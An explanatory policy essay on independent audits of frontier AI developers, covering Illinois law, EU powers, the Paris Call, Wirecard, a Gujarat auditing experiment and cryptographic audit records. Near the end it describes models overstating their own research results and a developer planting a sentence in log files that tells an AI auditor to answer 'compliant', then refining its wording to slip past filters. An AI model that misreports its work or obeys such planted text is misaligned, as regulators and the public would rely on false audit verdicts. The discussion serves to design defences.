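Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits must begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each year, an outside auditor with expertise in frontier safety must examine the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, also covers developers' use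 of third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

Under the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the law, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, although the developer can require it to read them on the developer's premises and forbid copies. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days.

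This audit mostly checks whether the company follows its own rules. If the example developer's safety framework promised one weak test and the company ran it, the auditor could truthfully report compliance. The bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer had no other model of that size, its false total would exempt it from the audit that might have exposed the figure as false.

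Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may itself evaluate a model when the information it has requested is insufficient or when it suspects a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including source code. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, but they do not require the Commission to examine any provider every year. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk obligations, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

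The Paris Call, which governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, is weaker than either. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers agree to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in keeping with existing practices. An earlier passage commits all signatories to independent third-party evaluation without that condition. A critic could hold a company to the stronger wording, but the declaration has no penalty for ignoring it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

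### When the client pays

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held Wirecard's money, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and Wirecard itself.

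Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard and Enron as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. That explanation fits Wirecard poorly because its auditor, EY, is one of the world's four largest accounting firms, though the partners who handled the account may have depended on it much more than the firm did. The simpler lesson is that EY accepted Wirecard's evidence for a fact that a third party could have confirmed. An AI auditor would make the same mistake by relying on the operation count in the developer's log without asking the cloud provider how many chips the developer had rented.

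Better evidence on who should pay comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. A firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Yet Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

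The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
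4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings lay just below it. Under the new one, auditors were 80 percent less likely to do this. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

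Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more honest reporting when the plant did not choose or pay the auditor. This is strong evidence that letting plants choose and pay their auditors corrupted the reports.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is only non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. The new system also did not increase coverage. In the first year, 70 percent of its plants filed an audit report, compared with 74 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

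Illinois has adopted little of this package. The engrossed bill usefully bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring in more work. They want auditors to be paid differently, and require this from the third level up.

Having few clients makes the problem harder. Financial regulators often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, at equal fees, would need at least ten clients to keep each at 10 percent, or seven to keep each under 15 percent. With 5 to 15 such developers in all, the market could support perhaps one or two such firms.

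### Remedies that a contract could administer

The Gujarat experiment used no smart contract, but much of the new system consisted of steps that one could carry out. For the example developer, it might work like this:

1. Developers pay their audit fees into the contract before anyone knows who the auditors will be.
2. The contract picks a firm from an approved list, using a public random value that appears after the list is final.
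3. The auditor posts a commitment to each of her findings.
4. A later random value selects 20 percent of the findings for a second team to repeat.
5. The contract compares the two sets of results and pays according to a published formula.

The developer could then no longer pick a lenient auditor or withhold the auditor's fee. People would still have to approve the firms, set the fee and repeat the work. Random choice also gives little protection when the list of firms is short. If one of three firms is corrupt, the developer has a one in three chance of getting it.

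Duflo and colleagues subtracted the second team's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant, expressed the difference in standard deviations, and averaged the results for air and for water. As written, their formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another by the same amount could score as perfectly accurate. A contract that applied the formula automatically should use the absolute value of each error.

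More seriously, such modest incentives may not work where the stakes are much higher. In Gujarat, the best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees, or roughly $350, more per audit than the worst-paid. Suppose the example developer, with $2 billion to gain, offers an auditor $20 million for one false finding. If the second team has a 20 percent chance of checking that finding and the auditor keeps the bribe either way, taking it is profitable on average unless being caught would cost her more than $100 million. That is about a hundred times the likely fee for a second-level audit. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

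Repeating a measurement also works better for some findings than others. A second team can replay a training step or rerun a chemistry test, but if two experts disagree about a safety case, a smart contract provides no way to determine which of them was careless.

### Holding the auditor to her opinion

The three properties of a trustworthy record can apply to the auditor as well as the developer. Suppose the auditor signs an opinion that the example run stayed within its safety plan. For non-repudiation, the opinion should include the log head for day 90, the standard she applied, the level of assurance and anything she left out. She cannot later say that she examined different entries, and the developer cannot use the opinion to vouch for a version of the model that it fine-tuned on day 120.

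Brundage and colleagues want each audit opinion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold. If the fingerprint of the released weights stopped matching the one in the opinion, software could mark the opinion as out of date the same day.

Non-equivocation is harder, because different readers are supposed to get different documents. Brundage and colleagues would give the company's board the full report and let the public see a summary or redacted version. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, even the state receives a redacted copy. An auditor could exploit this by warning the board while reassuring the public.

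A Merkle tree can let readers tell honest redaction from this kind of deceit. The auditor hashes each paragraph with its own salt, builds a tree from the hashes and signs the root. The developer may then replace a secret paragraph with its hash, and every reader can check that the remaining paragraphs belong to the same signed report and see how many are missing. This doesn't work for a summary, because a hash can't show that a summary is fair. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor vouch for the summary.

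Versions can diverge without any bad intent. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the version on the French presidency's site, calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, as does the Dutch version. The Canadian version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), omits verification. It also lists six states and ten companies as signatories and notes that the list is still being updated, while the Dutch page lists nine of each. The Canadian version is probably an earlier draft. Comparing hashes would have shown immediately that the texts differed, but not which one the leaders had signed.

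Non-frameability should protect an honest auditor from blame for evidence that someone hid from her. The log can help if it records her questions. Suppose she asks on day 95 for a list of all rented chips, and the developer signs a receipt for the question and then the answer "none". If 10,000 rented chips are discovered a year later, those entries show that she asked and that the developer lied. They also protect the developer from an auditor who falsely claims that it refused her a document.

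Auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a developer denies access without good reason, as Brundage and colleagues recommend and existing standards for financial audits already provide. But if the auditor never asked about rented chips, the log cannot show how much blame belongs to the developer for concealing them and how much to the auditor for not thinking to ask. Someone has to judge that by deciding what a competent auditor would have asked.

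### What a log cannot show about diligence

A log could record that the auditor opened a 200-page safety case at 9:02, closed it at 9:40 and interviewed twelve employees that week, but not whether she understood the document or noticed that two of the employees contradicted each other. If the Gujarat auditors had kept tamper-evident logs, the logs would have preserved the readings they invented.

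The best clues to careless work there came from outside the reports. Auditors charged less than an audit cost to do, and too many readings fell just under the limit. A regulator could look for the same signs in AI, such as an audit priced far below the cost of the computing it requires, or a cluster of developers whose training totals fall just under 10^26 operations.

Repeating an audit is a more direct test. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. This body could give a second auditor the same access, see whether she reached the same conclusion, and withdraw a careless audit firm's accreditation.

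The oversight body could also plant errors to test the auditor. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. With the developer's help, the oversight body could put 20 false records among the auditor's records and log a commitment to the list of false records beforehand. An auditor who read only a tenth of the records would find about two of them. The commitment also protects the auditor, because the body could not later pass off a genuine oddity as one of its planted errors. However, a clever auditor might learn to recognise planted errors, and the test covers only the part of her job that involves finding false numbers.

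Harsher penalties for mistakes could discourage auditors from examining the riskiest systems. Auditing firms are small compared with the companies they examine, and Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits could make them turn such work down. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, drawn narrowly enough that somebody remains liable for any harm.

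### An AI system as the auditor

A developer might let a machine read what it would never show to a person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed this in 2025 for checks between states, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could analyse or summarise records too sensitive to share directly. They include such methods in the research and trials they recommend. For the example developer, an audit of this kind could work as follows:

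1. The developer and the regulator agree on a model, its instructions, the question and the permitted answers, and log a hash of each.
2. The developer loads its records into an enclave, which checks them against the log head.
3. The model reads the records and may ask for more.
4. The enclave releases one of four answers: "compliant", "not compliant", "unclear" or "access refused".
5. The enclave erases its working memory but keeps an encrypted transcript in case of an appeal.

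An answer chosen from four options reveals at most two bits of information, but a regulator who could freely choose new questions might in principle extract a 256-bit key with 128 questions. The parties therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

Such a system could read every message and log entry from the 90-day run, while a human team would have to sample them. The prospect of a job at the company would not influence its findings, and it could not take secrets to a rival if the enclave holds. An oversight body could also test it beforehand more thoroughly than any human auditor, by running it on thousands of sets of records with planted errors and publishing how often it missed an error or raised a false alarm.

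Shared blind spots are a serious weakness of using several AI models as auditors. Suppose each of three models misses a concealed run 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if a single trick that fools all of them accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, adding more models that it also fools cannot bring the joint miss rate below 8 percent. Models trained on similar data may well share such weaknesses. The most capable models also come from the companies that need auditing, so a developer's own model, or a competitor's, might audit its records.

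A developer could also write records that manipulate the model reading them, for example by hiding a sentence in a log file that tells the model to answer "compliant". Filters may catch anything so crude, but a developer with its own copy of the model can test different wordings before submitting the records. If each rewording had an independent 1 percent chance of changing the verdict, 300 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The parties can make this harder by having the developer commit to its records first and then choosing the model at random, although a patient developer could test its records against every model on the list.

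The model may also be wrong without any interference. In the Epoch AI test described earlier, models overstated the results of their own research. No one could detect such a mistake from a verdict without reasons, so the transcript matters. If the developer appealed, a few people whom both sides trusted could read the model's reasoning in it, though they would also see some of the secrets. Like a human auditor, the model can be misled by omissions. If the developer left the 10,000 rented chips out of the records, the model would find no trace of them and could not go and look for them.

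Nobody can fine an AI system, take away its licence or call it as a witness. The engrossed Illinois bill requires a lead auditor to sign the report, and its definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other organisations. A firm could use an AI system to read the records and still sign the opinion itself, which would give a court someone to hold responsible. The signing auditor would have to decide how much of the system's work to check, and if she isn't allowed to see the records, she can check very little.
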